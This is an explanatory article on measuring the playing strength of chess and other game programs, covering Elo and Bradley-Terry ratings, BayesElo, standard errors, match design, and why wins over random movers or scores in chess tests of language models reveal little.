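# Measuring the Strength of Game-Playing Programs: Ratings, Fair Matches and the Problem of Weak Opponents

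## Playing strength and what it takes to measure it

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or shogi. Its playing strength is how well it does against other players. Testers can't read this strength from the code, so they have the program play games and estimate its strength from the number of wins, draws and losses. Programmers do this to find out whether a change helped, researchers to support a claim that a new method works, and makers of rating lists to rank programs.

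Chess has a long record of such testing, much of it public. Chess programs overtook the best human players about twenty years ago, which made the strongest programs harder to measure, because people no longer serve as a yardstick for them.

### How an engine chooses a move

The engine is the part of a chess program that chooses the moves, while a separate graphical interface displays the board. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon described a design that most strong engines still follow in outline. It combines a formula for judging positions with a search through possible continuations.

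The formula, or evaluation function, turns a position into a number. In Shannon's example, a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Most of the number is White's total minus Black's, with small corrections for weak pawns and for how many legal moves each side has. The strongest engines now compute the number with a neural network instead of a hand-written formula.

The search lists every legal move, then every reply to each, and so on down to some depth. The engine evaluates the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side will pick its best move, a rule programmers call minimax. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three moves. Against Black's best replies, they score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first, even if the other two would have gained more against a careless reply.

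More thinking time usually helps because the evaluation is crude. If the search stops just after White takes a queen, the formula scores White as a queen ahead, even if Black can recapture on the next move. Searching one step further corrects the mistake. But the number of continuations grows rapidly with depth. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and three moves by each side give roughly a billion. Shannon estimated that a machine evaluating a million positions a second would need more than 16 minutes per move at that depth.

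Today's engines search much deeper by discarding most moves early. According to the documentation of Stockfish, a free engine that has long been among the strongest, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per turn on average in its deepest searches. The engine completes a shallow search first, then repeatedly searches deeper until its time runs out, so giving it more time lets it search deeper.

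Testers write a time control as base plus increment, so 60+0.6 means 60 seconds of thinking time for the game plus 0.6 seconds for every move. Stockfish's *Useful data*, a page of the project's own measurements, includes a 1,000-game match between two copies of one engine, one playing at 60+0.6 and the other with eight times as long. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5.

Each further doubling of thinking time tends to add less strength, as Rebel's *time odds matches* found most clearly for the engine Komodo Dragon 2.5. Some programs do not search at all but pass the position through a neural network once and play the top-ranked move, so extra time does not help them unless somebody adds a search. In *CHSM8*, a technical report on one such network, Badanin (2026) tested a rival network, ChessLFM, with and without search. A shallow search raised its Elo rating, the number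 used to rank chess players, from 1687 to 2001, but each move took about 30 times as long.

### Counting results

A win is worth 1 point, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. The score is the total points divided by the number of games.

The American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura played fourteen blitz games against Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that started each game without one of its rooks. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reported that Leela won seven games, lost two and drew five. Counting each draw as half a point, Leela scored 9.5 out of 14, or 68%.

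The score doesn't show how many games were won, drawn and lost. In an example from the Stockfish documentation, one engine wins 19 of 100 games against another, loses 2 and draws 79. It wins 19 of the 21 decisive games, yet its score is only 58.5%. This is common between top engines, since most of their games from balanced positions end in draws.

Testers usually convert scores into Elo ratings, which assign each player a number so that the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score between them. For instance, a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 76%.

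### A score belongs to a program, an opponent and a set of conditions

Leela's 68% result depends on the opponent, Nakamura, and on the match conditions. Leela played without a rook, at three minutes plus two seconds a move, on particular hardware. In an earlier blitz match, playing without only a knight, the engine had beaten Nakamura 14 to 2.

The same two programs can score very differently against each other when their thinking time changes. The Stockfish data include several matches between version 17 and the older version 14, each more than 70,000 games long. Version 17 scored 72% when both sides had 10+0.1, 51% when version 14 had six times as long, and 47% when version 14 had eight times as long. A tester who reported only the last match could truthfully write that version 14 had won.

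The choice of opponent matters as much and can reverse a ranking. Badanin rated several chess networks by their games against a copy of Stockfish limited to a nominal rating of 2000. A network called Otter was rated 2021, and Badanin's own CHSM8-PLAYER-BASE was rated 1890. In 1,000 games between the two, CHSM8-PLAYER-BASE scored 56% despite its lower rating.

"Stronger" always means stronger than a particular opponent or method, under particular conditions. The baseline is the opponent or method that a new one is compared with to claim an improvement. A claim of improvement that leaves out the baseline is incomplete, like a score that leaves out the opponent.

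### Three ways of measuring

Testers rate a program relative to others by having it play an opponent panel, a fixed set of engines whose ratings they already know from games under similar conditions. Its scores against the panel give it a rating on the same scale, so readers can compare two programs that have never met but have faced the same panel. Badanin's weakened Stockfish amounts to a panel with one member, and the Otter result shows the risk of using a single opponent, which may happen to suit one program better than another.

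A developer who has just changed a program usually wants to know only whether the change helped. The natural opponent is then a reference version, a fixed earlier version of the same program. If the two differ only in the change, any gap in score comes from the change or from chance, and enough games will make chance an unlikely explanation. The testing site NextChessMove (*Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*, 2026) had every new development build of Stockfish play 20,000 games against Stockfish 14, and its later tests use Stockfish 15. The Stockfish project makes the same kind of comparison for its public releases, and it reported a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18 when it announced version 19. That figure measures the progress between versions but not how strong either one is, since two programs that any beginner could beat might also be 44 points apart.

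Testers use games against people to answer a third question, how the program compares with human players. This method barely works for the strongest engines, because people must take at least a handful of wins and draws from an engine to place it on the human scale. The Stockfish documentation therefore calls a human-scale rating for the engine almost impossible. Handicaps recover some of the information. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses for Leela in blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, in which Leela again played without a rook. The engine scored 75% despite a handicap that would be huge between grandmasters. Testers can also give the engine less time. When version 11 was released, the Stockfish team estimated that the engine could hold its own against the human world champion even if the champion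 had a thousand times as much thinking time.

Further down the scale people remain useful opponents, though a rating earned against them need not carry over to machines. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, put a chess network that plays without search on Lichess, a free online chess site. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against other programs. They had three possible explanations for the gap of almost 600 points:

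- People tend to resign lost positions. Programs play on, and this network sometimes failed to finish off a won game.
- Most people on the site rarely play programs, so the two groups' ratings may not be on a common scale.
- The network made occasional tactical slips, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

Ruoss and colleagues did not settle which of these was responsible. In their abstract, they report the rating against people and describe it as grandmaster level "against humans", a qualifier that is essential to the claim.

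### One program, three results

To see how these measurements differ, suppose a programmer has spent a month rewriting the evaluation function of a program called Tinker and now runs three matches.

Tinker first plays a random mover, a program that picks any legal move with equal probability, and wins 100 games to 0. It then scores 50% against its own version from a month ago. Finally, it loses every game to an engine at the level of an ordinary club player, someone who competes regularly but holds no title.

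All three results are true. The win over the random mover is evidence that Tinker plays legal moves, does not crash and can deliver checkmate, which is useful to know about a new program. It is very weak evidence of anything more, because a program slightly better than Tinker and a vastly better one would both win 100 to 0. Shannon tried a few games against random play in the 1940s and generally gave checkmate in four or five moves.

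The 50% score suggests that the month's work on the new evaluation function has made the program neither better nor worse. It doesn't show how well the program plays, since two world-class engines of equal strength would also split the points, and so would two random movers. Only the match against the club-level engine compares Tinker with players whose strength other people know, and its one-sided result shows that Tinker is clearly below club level but not how far below. To find out, the author would need opponents between the random mover and the club-level engine, against whom Tinker wins some games and loses others.

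If the author published only the first match, the announcement could be accurate and still give most readers a badly wrong idea of the program's strength. Results from real systems can be similarly misleading. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the language model o3, on its low reasoning setting, won 90% of its games against a random mover but earned a rating of only about 758 against an engine with adjustable strength.

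### What a test has to fix

Since the score depends on so much besides the program, whoever runs a test has to settle the rest beforehand and report it.

Measuring a program's strength starts with choosing its opponents, including their versions and settings. Leaving that choice to circumstance causes problems. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies how a chess network's play improves from layer to layer, and one of its tests ran different layers as separate bots on Lichess. The site's rules let them play only other bots, and weak bots were scarce, so the weakest layers met the same few opponents repeatedly.

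A time control in seconds is incomplete unless the hardware is also specified, because a faster computer examines more positions in the same time.

Testers start games from a list of different openings because many engines always play the same move in the same position. Shannon noticed, before anyone had built such a machine, that an opponent who beats it once can repeat the moves and win every time. Two such engines that always begin from the normal starting position may also play the same game over and over, and the repeats add no information. The Lichess bots had this problem too, although they varied their first five moves. The choice of openings also affects the score. In the Stockfish data, version 17 scored 72% against version 14 at 60+0.6 from openings that already favour one side, and 60% from more balanced ones.

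The more games programs play, the less their results depend on luck. Badanin gives a margin of error of about 50 Elo points either way at 200 games and about 21 at 2,000. Even with 1,000 games per batch, the same network was rated 1817 in one batch and 1776 in another.

The rule for stopping a match is easy to overlook, but it can produce a lead for an engine that is no stronger than its opponent. If two equal engines never draw and the tester stops as soon as the new one is ahead, the match has about a 92% chance of ending with the new engine ahead within 100 games, even though each game is fair. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a public contest whose organisers guarded against this in advance. They offered $300 to the first titled player with an established blitz rating above 2500 who could win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games against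 Leela, with the engine giving up its queen for a knight. The 30-game requirement meant that a player could not win the first game and leave with the prize.

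## Turning game results into ratings: the Elo model

The Elo formula turns a rating difference into a predicted score. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A tester who has observed a score s can run the formula backwards to get the rating difference:

d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

| Rating difference d | Expected score E | Points won per point lost |
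|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 1 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 |

Each additional 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio in the last column by ten. An expected score of 76% can mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins, 48 draws and no losses.

### Where the formula comes from

The physicist Arpad Elo developed the system for chess. The US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960 and FIDE, the international federation, in 1970. Elo assumed that a player's performance varies from game to game, following a bell curve around that player's average, and that whoever performs better in a game wins it. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, traces this idea to Thurstone's 1927 model of paired comparisons.

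Most rating systems have since replaced Elo's curve with the logistic formula above. The two are nearly identical for modest rating gaps but differ more for large ones. FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025) gives the logistic formula, but FIDE's rating regulations still use a table with slightly different values. The table agrees with the formula at 100 and 200 points, but at 400 points it gives 92% where the formula gives 91%. It converts a 99% score into 677 points, where the formula gives 798.

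The logistic version is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 in different units. In that model each player i has a positive strength γᵢ, and

P(i beats j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

A player with three times the opponent's strength therefore wins three games out of four. If we write each strength as γ = 10^(R/400), where R is the player's rating, and divide top and bottom by γᵢ, we get the Elo formula with d = Rᵢ − Rⱼ.

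### Updating after every game

Federations rate people, whose strength changes, so they adjust the ratings as results come in:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the result (1, 0.5 or 0) and K scales the rating change. FIDE (2023) uses a K of 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. A player rated 1800 with a K of 20 has an expected score of 0.24 against someone rated 2000, so a win adds about 15 points, a draw adds about 5, and a loss subtracts about 5.

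A large K lets a rating catch up quickly with an improving player but also makes it fluctuate more. Szczecinski simulated a league of 30 players whose strength never changed. With K averaging 20, the ratings took roughly 70 to 100 games to settle and then fluctuated with a standard deviation of about 42 points. With a K of 60, they settled faster, but the standard deviation was about 76 points.

This noise also biases predictions. Some players are at the top of a list partly because of recent luck, so top players score less on average than their ratings predict. In a 2011 analysis that Szczecinski cites, Jeff Sonas found that the formula fitted real results only if its constant of 400 was raised to about 500, which lowers the expected score for a 200-point lead from 76% to about 72%. In March 2024, FIDE built on a proposal by Sonas and compressed its rating scale so that results would again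 match its table of expected scores.

A fixed version of a program doesn't improve, so its first game is as informative as its last, but the running update gives later games more weight. For example, a program might start at 2000, with a K of 20, and play ten games against an opponent whose rating stays at 2000. It ends at 1994 if it wins five and then loses five, but at 2006 if the losses come first.

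For computers, it makes more sense to fit all the games at once, as Coulom recommends in *Whole-History Rating*. Coulom also describes another way that running updates waste information. Suppose A and B have played many games against each other but none against anyone else, and A then plays established opponents and turns out to be much stronger than its rating. B must be stronger too, but a running system leaves B's rating unchanged.

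Fitting ratings to all the games at once predicted winners slightly better than running Elo updates, even for human players. On about 2.3 million games from a Go server, it picked the winner 55.7% of the time, against 55.1% for Elo. Coulom found this surprising because many players on the server were beginners who improved a lot during the test period.

### Fitting all the games at once

The standard way to fit ratings is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the ratings that make the observed results most probable. The simplest case is one program playing opponents whose ratings the tester treats as known.

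Tinker, the imaginary program that easily beat a random mover and lost every game to a club-level engine, now faces three opponents of intermediate strength, rated 1000, 1200 and 1400. It plays 100 games against each and scores 180 points out of 300.

Leaving draws aside for the moment, the probability of a whole set of results is the product of the probabilities of the single games. It is easier to work with its logarithm, which is a sum and peaks at the same rating:

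ln L = Σ [S × ln E + (1 − S) × ln(1 − E)]

As Tinker's assumed rating R goes up, each E rises at the rate c × E × (1 − E), where c = ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576. Putting this into the derivative of ln L makes most of the terms cancel, and what remains is

slope of ln L = c × Σ (S − E)

The slope is zero at the rating where Tinker's expected points equal the points it won. Tinker's result is better than expected at any lower rating and worse at any higher one, so there is only one solution, which a computer can quickly find by trial and error. The solution is 1286. At that rating, Tinker's expected points are 83.8 against the weakest opponent, 62.1 against the middle one and 34.1 against the strongest, for a total of 180.

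Of Tinker's results, only the total score enters the equation, so Tinker would also get 1286 if it had scored 60 points against each opponent. That would be a strange result, though, and a good reason to distrust the model.

If we treat all 300 games as if they were against one opponent with the average rating, 1200, a 60% score gives a rating of 1270, which is 16 points too low. This shortcut can cause much larger errors. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* gives an example from Elostat, an older rating program that used it. A beat B, B drew with C, and C beat D. Elostat rated B 218 points above C, although the only evidence about their relative strength was a draw.

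If the opponents' ratings are also unknown, the program adjusts all the ratings until the same condition holds for every player. The running update is closely related to this fit. Szczecinski shows that with the logistic curve, and only with that curve, each update is a small step in the direction that makes the latest result more probable. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, find that running ratings tend to fluctuate around the maximum-likelihood ratings.

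### How uncertain a rating is

The same calculation gives the uncertainty. If the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, then even a slightly different rating would make the results much less probable, and the data pin the rating down well. Fisher information measures this sharpness. It is minus the second derivative of ln L, which here equals c² × Σ E(1 − E). The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is one over its square root:

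standard error = 173.7 / √(Σ E(1 − E))

The 173.7 is 1/c. For Tinker the sum is 59.6, so the standard error is 22.5 points. A 95% margin is about twice that, which puts Tinker between 1242 and 1330. This calculation treats the opponents' ratings as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

In a match of n games between equal players without draws, every E is one half and every E(1 − E) is a quarter. The standard error then comes to about 347/√n:

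| Games | Standard error (Elo) | 95% margin (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63 | ±124 |
| 100 | 35 | ±68 |
| 1,000 | 11 | ±22 |

A program that scores 50% over 30 games could easily be 100 Elo points stronger or weaker than its opponent. Halving this margin of error takes four times as many games.

Draws make the estimate more precise, because a drawn game lands in the middle and adds less scatter than a win or a loss. To see by how much, let w be the share of wins, q the share of draws, and s = w + q/2 the score. The average of the squared results is w + q/4, since a draw contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The variance of a single result is therefore

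w + q/4 − s² = s(1 − s) − q/4

Without draws it would be s(1 − s), so each draw takes something off. In a match between two players, the observed score is still the maximum-likelihood estimate of the expected score. Its standard error is the square root of the variance divided by n, and we convert it to Elo points by dividing by the slope of the Elo curve, c × s(1 − s):

standard error = 173.7 × √(s(1 − s) − q/4) / (s(1 − s) × √n)

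For equal players this becomes 347 × √(1 − q)/√n. If three quarters of the games are draws, the error is half what it would be with no draws. The formula assumes that games are independent, which isn't quite right when testers play each opening twice, swapping colours. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* therefore describes a calculation on pairs of games.

The Stockfish team's example of 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws shows how draws affect the error estimate. The score is 58.5%, which converts to 400 × log₁₀(0.585/0.415), or about 60 Elo. Accounting for the draws gives a standard error of 15 Elo and a 95% range of about 30 to 90. A tester who ignored them when calculating the error would get a standard error of 35 and a range that includes zero, and might conclude that the match hadn't shown which program was stronger.

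The evidence that the first engine is stronger is very good. If the two engines were equal, the first would win at least 19 of 21 decisive games in only about 1 in 9,000 such sets. But the difference is small on the Elo scale, because most games end in draws. Rating the engines on their decisive games alone would give a gap of about 390 points and a badly wrong prediction of the next match's score.

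### What BayesElo adds

Plain maximum likelihood gives no finite rating to a player who wins every game, because a higher rating always makes a perfect score more probable. In its regulations, FIDE calls the rating difference "indeterminate" in this case and sets it to 800 points by convention.

Coulom's free program BayesElo, which many engine testers have used, deals with this by adding a prior, an assumption about the ratings before any games are played. The prior makes it more probable that players are close in strength, so a large rating gap requires evidence from many games. BayesElo puts the winner 82 points ahead after one win and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten, whereas Elostat gave 600 in both cases.

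A prior can be as simple as a few imaginary games. In *Whole-History Rating*, Coulom gives each player one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent rated zero. FIDE does something similar for newcomers, whose first rating includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800.

BayesElo also models draws and the advantage of moving first. The forum user Edmund, in *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, writes out its formulas, in which f(x) = 1/(1 + 10^(x/400)):

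P(White wins) = f(Black's rating − White's rating − advantage + draw)

P(Black wins) = f(White's rating − Black's rating + advantage + draw)

The remaining probability goes to a draw. BayesElo's default settings are 32.8 for the advantage of moving first and 97.3 for draws. Between equal players, they give 41% White wins, 32% Black wins and 27% draws. Because White is expected to do a little better, BayesElo rates a player who draws as Black slightly above the opponent.

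The fixed draw setting is the weakness. *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) notes that strong chess players draw more often than weak ones and warns that ratings that ignore this may be unreliable. Edmund found the same pattern among engines in nearly 395,000 games from CCRL, a volunteer-run rating list. The best-fitting draw setting rose from about 52 for the weakest engines to about 180 for the strongest.

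Kaufman (2021), in *BayesianElo or Ordo*, objected that BayesElo shrinks the rating gap between two engines when they draw a lot. Another forum member tested this with a 76% score made up of 52% wins and 48% draws. BayesElo put the engines 160 points apart, while the plain Elo formula gives 200. The gap is smaller because BayesElo treats a draw as a win and a loss together, which pulls the ratings closer than counting it as half a point would.

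A better draw setting can undo some of the shrinkage. In Edmund's thread, Adam Hair recalculated the CCRL list with a draw setting fitted to its own games, and the gap between the top and bottom engines grew from 1,392 points to 1,498. Reducing the prior to almost nothing added only 8 points. Two lists based on the same games can therefore show different gaps, so a published rating should come with the name and settings of the software that produced it.

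### Only differences have meaning

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating on a list changes none of its predictions, and no set of games can show which version is right. Whoever makes the list has to fix either one player's rating or the average, and this anchor sets the level of all the other ratings. Some lists put Stockfish 15.1 above 4000, but that figure can't be interpreted without knowing which player or average the list used as its anchor and what rating it was given.

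The players also have to be connected by games, directly or through common opponents. Two unconnected groups can each have ratings that are valid within the group, but the rating difference between the groups is undefined. This is why the Stockfish documentation warns against comparing ratings from pools with different anchors.

### What the model assumes

Elo's model describes a player by a single number, so it cannot show that an engine plays endgames better than openings or does especially well against a certain style. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, published in the magazine Chance, adds that the model assumes every player's performance varies by the same amount, although stronger players may well be more consistent. The article still considers the model's predictions reasonable approximations.

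When testers fit all games at once, they also assume that strength stays fixed. An engine that remembers its losses and avoids those openings violates this assumption. In *Derivation of bayeselo formula*, Coulom advises developers to test changes in their program against opponents that don't learn.

Finally, the rating gaps must add up. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, then A must be 400 above C and should score 91% against it, even if the two have never played. This fails in rock-paper-scissors. The three moves get the same rating if they meet equally often, so the formula predicts 50% for pairings in which one side always wins. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues conclude in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) that Elo has no predictive power there.

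Chess engines are nowhere near that extreme, but the errors can be large. Badanin's CHSM8-PLAYER-BASE was rated 131 points below Otter, which predicts that it would score 32% against Otter, but it scored 56%. Playing more games doesn't fix this. Hamilton and colleagues prove that when the gaps don't add up, the ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets, so an organiser can change the long-run ratings by changing the schedule.

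## Why beating a very weak program says little

Tinker, the imaginary program with a rewritten evaluation function, beat a random mover 100 games to 0. A far stronger program would have done the same. When one side is almost certain to win, the tester learns almost nothing from the game.

### How much one game reveals

Suppose a programmer makes a change that improves a program by 10 Elo points. If we ignore draws and let p be the program's expected score per game, the rating formula implies that each extra Elo point raises p by about 0.00576 × p(1 − p). Over 1,000 games, the change adds about 14 points to the program's total score against an equal opponent, but only about half a point against an opponent rated 800 Elo points lower, where the program already scores 99%.

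Luck matters less in a one-sided match, but not by enough to make up for this. The standard deviation of a single result is √(p(1 − p)), so over 1,000 games the standard deviation of the total is about 16 points in the even match and 3 in the lopsided one. The gain is 0.9 standard deviations in the even match and 0.18 in the lopsided one. The number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of that figure, so detecting the same change takes about 25 times as many games against the weak opponent.

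Dividing c × p(1 − p) by √(p(1 − p)) and squaring the result gives c² × p(1 − p), which is the Fisher information from one game. It is largest when p is one half. The table shows how many games it takes to measure a rating difference to within 50 points with 95% confidence.

| Rating gap | Expected score | Games needed | Games the stronger side loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 190 | 93 |
| 200 | 76% | 250 | 61 |
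| 400 | 90.9% | 560 | 51 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 4,700 | 47 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 46,000 | 46 |

The last column hardly changes once the gap is large. Nearly all the information then comes from upsets, and the tester needs almost 50 of them. Against a program that moves at random, upsets may never happen, and any that do are more likely to come from the stronger program crashing or running out of time than from it playing badly.

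In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) used the same principle to choose pairings in a chess competition between language models. They rated the models with Glicko, a relative of Elo that also stores the uncertainty of each rating. They proved that a game reduces a player's uncertainty most when the opponent has a similar rating that is already well established. A newcomer's uncertainty starts at 350 points and falls below 100 in about 30 games when its opponents are chosen this way.

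### What a perfect score proves

A perfect score gives no finite best estimate of the rating gap, but a tester can set a lower limit by ruling out any win probability p that would make such a score rarer than 1 in 20. The chance of 100 straight wins is p¹⁰⁰, so the limit is where p¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.9705. The corresponding Elo gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.9705/0.0295), or about 607 points.

| Straight wins | Lowest plausible expected score | Lead of at least |
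|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.1% | 183 |
| 30 | 90.5% | 391 |
| 100 | 97.0% | 607 |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 1,009 |

The limits also hold for games that can end in draws, because a player's expected score is never lower than its chance of winning. Playing ten times as many games raises the limit by only about 400 points.

Winning every game, however long the match, sets no upper limit on how much stronger the winner is. A program 1,000 rating points ahead would win all 100 games of a match 73% of the time, and one 2,000 points ahead would do so 99.9% of the time, so Tinker's lead could be either size.

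A lead of 607 points over a random mover also doesn't show that a program is as strong as the average user of the playing site Chess.com. Kolasani and colleagues had a random mover play 1,000 games against each of four weak engine settings and rated it at −122 on a scale meant to match the site's. On that scale, Tinker's 100 wins establish a rating of at least about 485, while the average user is at 611.

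### LLM CHESS: a random mover first, then an engine

Kolasani and colleagues had good reason to start with a random opponent in LLM CHESS, their test of language models from 2025 and earlier. In early trials, many models had done badly even against random moves. They wanted to know whether a model could follow instructions well enough to finish a legal game, with the opponent's skill affecting the result as little as possible. Playing against random moves was also an easy way to decide which models were worth testing against an engine.

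Each model played 30 games as Black. Every turn began a new conversation with no record of earlier moves, and the model had to reply with one of three commands: show the board, list the legal moves, or make a move. It lost the game if it failed three times in a row to give a valid command or used up ten exchanges without moving. A game still unfinished after 100 moves by each side was a draw.

Of the models tested, 44 scored at least something. They fall into two groups, depending on whether their developers had trained them to reason at length before answering:

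| | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

Another 35 models lost every game, always by failing to follow instructions. The random mover itself hardly ever checkmated anyone.

These scores therefore depend heavily on how the test presents the game. On its low reasoning setting, o4-mini scored 73% under the standard rules. It scored 97% when Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the only command left was to make a move. That is a gain of about 400 Elo points for the same model. Qwen2.5-Max drew 58 of 60 games by reaching the move limit and lost the other two. The formula would rate it about level with a random mover, although its actual problem was that it could not finish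 a game.

The strongest models then played Dragon 1, an engine from the makers of Komodo with skill levels from 1 to 25. By its makers' estimate, level 1 plays like a Chess.com user rated 250, and each further level adds 125 points. The model o3, on its low setting, played six of the levels. The last column of the table gives the scores the Elo formula predicts from o3's final rating of 758, after removing the 35 points that Kolasani and colleagues added because the models always played Black.

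| Dragon level | Nominal rating | Games | o3's score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 33 | 81.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 375 | 33 | 72.7% | 88% |
| 3 | 500 | 33 | 75.8% | 78% |
| 4 | 625 | 33 | 68.2% | 64% |
| 5 | 750 | 32 | 71.9% | 46% |
| 10 | 1375 | 33 | 3.0% | 2% |

The games against level 10 make up a sixth of the total but supply less than 3% of the information about o3's rating. Leaving them out would change the rating by only about a point. The 32 games against level 5, the closest match, supply almost 30%.

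The standard-error formula gives a margin of about 65 points either way, which is probably too small because the scores don't fit the rating model well. Between levels 1 and 5, o3's score should have dropped by almost half, but it fell by only ten percentage points. Perhaps the lower levels are closer together than their nominal ratings suggest. Some of the losses may also have had nothing to do with chess, since Kolasani and colleagues counted a game as lost if the language model's server took too long to answer. They left such games out of the matches against the random mover.

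Even so, the engine games give a much better estimate than games against the random mover. Against the random mover, o3 won 90% of its games and drew the rest, a score of 95%. That converts to a lead of 512 points and, again allowing for the black pieces, a rating of about 425, more than 300 points below the rating from the engine games. In a longer run of 41 games, o3 won 38 and drew three. It drew those three because it failed to checkmate an opponent that was no threat to it, and two ended at the move limit and one by repetition.

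Scores against the random mover also obscured differences between the leading models. Against it, o3 on its low setting scored 96.3% and o4-mini on its high setting scored 96.1%. Against the two weakest levels of Dragon, o3 scored 77% and o4-mini 59%, though with so few games this gap is only just larger than chance would explain.

Newer language models play far better. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play four games against each of eight engines and rated the models on the Lichess scale. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 2201, GPT-5.6-Sol 2071 and the smaller GPT-5.6-Luna 1822. These ratings aren't directly comparable with o3's 758, which is on the Chess.com scale, but a model at this level would beat a random mover practically every time. With only 32 games per model, the top two ratings each have a margin of error of about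 175 points, so the order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain. More games would have been expensive, since a single game with Sol often cost more than $15.

Language models can also play each other, as they do in Kaggle's Game Arena, which opened in August 2025. This makes evenly matched opponents easier to find, but the ratings are only relative, so the best of a weak group can look impressive. Liu and colleagues therefore added two other players to their own pool of 2025 models: one that picks moves at random, and Maia-1100, a network trained to play like a human amateur. No language model beat Maia-1100, and a few ranked below the random player, mainly because they forfeited games by failing to produce legal moves.

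### Opponents that are too strong

A game provides as little information about a program's strength when its expected score is 99% as when it is 1%, so an opponent that always loses is as useless for measurement as one that always wins. Testers call this a ceiling effect when everyone scores close to the maximum, and a floor effect when everyone scores close to zero.

Bhaskar and colleagues chose eight engines with ratings from 1978 to 2865. This range suited the leading models but not C1-4B, a small language model that another group had trained for chess. C1-4B lost all 32 games. The published table gives it a rating of 514, with an asterisk noting the losses.

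C1-4B's rating of 514 is a placeholder. Applying the 1-in-20 rule to the eight opponents shows only that its true rating is probably below about 1,800. It could be as strong as a fairly good amateur or little better than a program that moves at random. Two experimental versions of Bhaskar and colleagues' own program are also listed at 514 with an asterisk, so all three programs look equally strong in the rating tables.

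Chess puzzles showed differences between programs that the games could not separate. Bhaskar and colleagues gave models 1,000 tactical positions and counted a position as passed if the first move did not lower the expected chance of winning by 10% or more. C1-4B passed 43.2% of the positions, and the two experimental versions passed 9.7% and 1.3%. Puzzles don't measure everything that matters in a full game. Weaker opponents would probably have separated the programs too.

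### Which part of the program won the games?

Tinker's 100 wins don't show that its rewritten evaluation function works, because Tinker also searches, and search alone can account for such a result.

Beal and Smith (1994) tested a chess program that used random numbers as evaluations. The program played at random when it looked only one move ahead, but its play improved rapidly when it searched deeper, even though the evaluations were still random.

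The explanation is that minimax favors moves that leave the opponent fewer replies, even when it scores positions at random. Suppose the program looks at its own move and the opponent's reply, and gives every resulting position a random number. One candidate move leaves the opponent 5 replies and another leaves 25. Because the program assumes the opponent will pick the lowest number, it gives the first move the lowest of 5 random numbers and the second the lowest of 25. The lowest of all 30 is equally likely to be any of them, so 25 times out of 30, or 83% of the time, it belongs to the second move and the program chooses the first.

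With a deeper search, the program also tends to choose moves that leave it many options later. Levene and Fenner proved a general version of this in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*. If move A gives the player at least as many options as move B at every later turn, and gives the opponent no more, then the search is at least as likely to choose A. In chess, having more moves than the opponent is often a good sign, so this tendency is useful even though nobody programmed it. They also showed that searching deeper does not always help. They proved that it does under extra assumptions about how good and bad moves differ, but real games satisfy these only approximately.

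A deeper search also finds checkmates, which alone could have explained the improvement. In the forum thread *random evaluation perturbation factor* (Althoff, Isenberg and Claessens), Gerd Isenberg described from memory how Beal and Smith dealt with this. They gave the random mover a search of the same depth but scored every final position as zero. The random mover could find checkmates as well as its opponent, and it still lost badly.

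Tinker's author could use the same method by making a copy of Tinker that has the same search but uses random numbers in place of the evaluation function, and having it play the random mover as well. If the copy also won 100 to 0, Tinker's wins would be no evidence for the new evaluation function. A direct match between Tinker and the copy would at least show whether the function is better than random numbers, although even a poor function could be.

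Bhaskar and colleagues performed an ablation, the removal of one component, on Queen, which they describe as a chess-language model that explains its moves and plays like a typical grandmaster. Queen joins a chess network from the Leela project, which already plays at a nearly superhuman level without search, to a small general-purpose language model with little or no chess training. Extra layers feed the chess network's internal signals to the language model as it writes.

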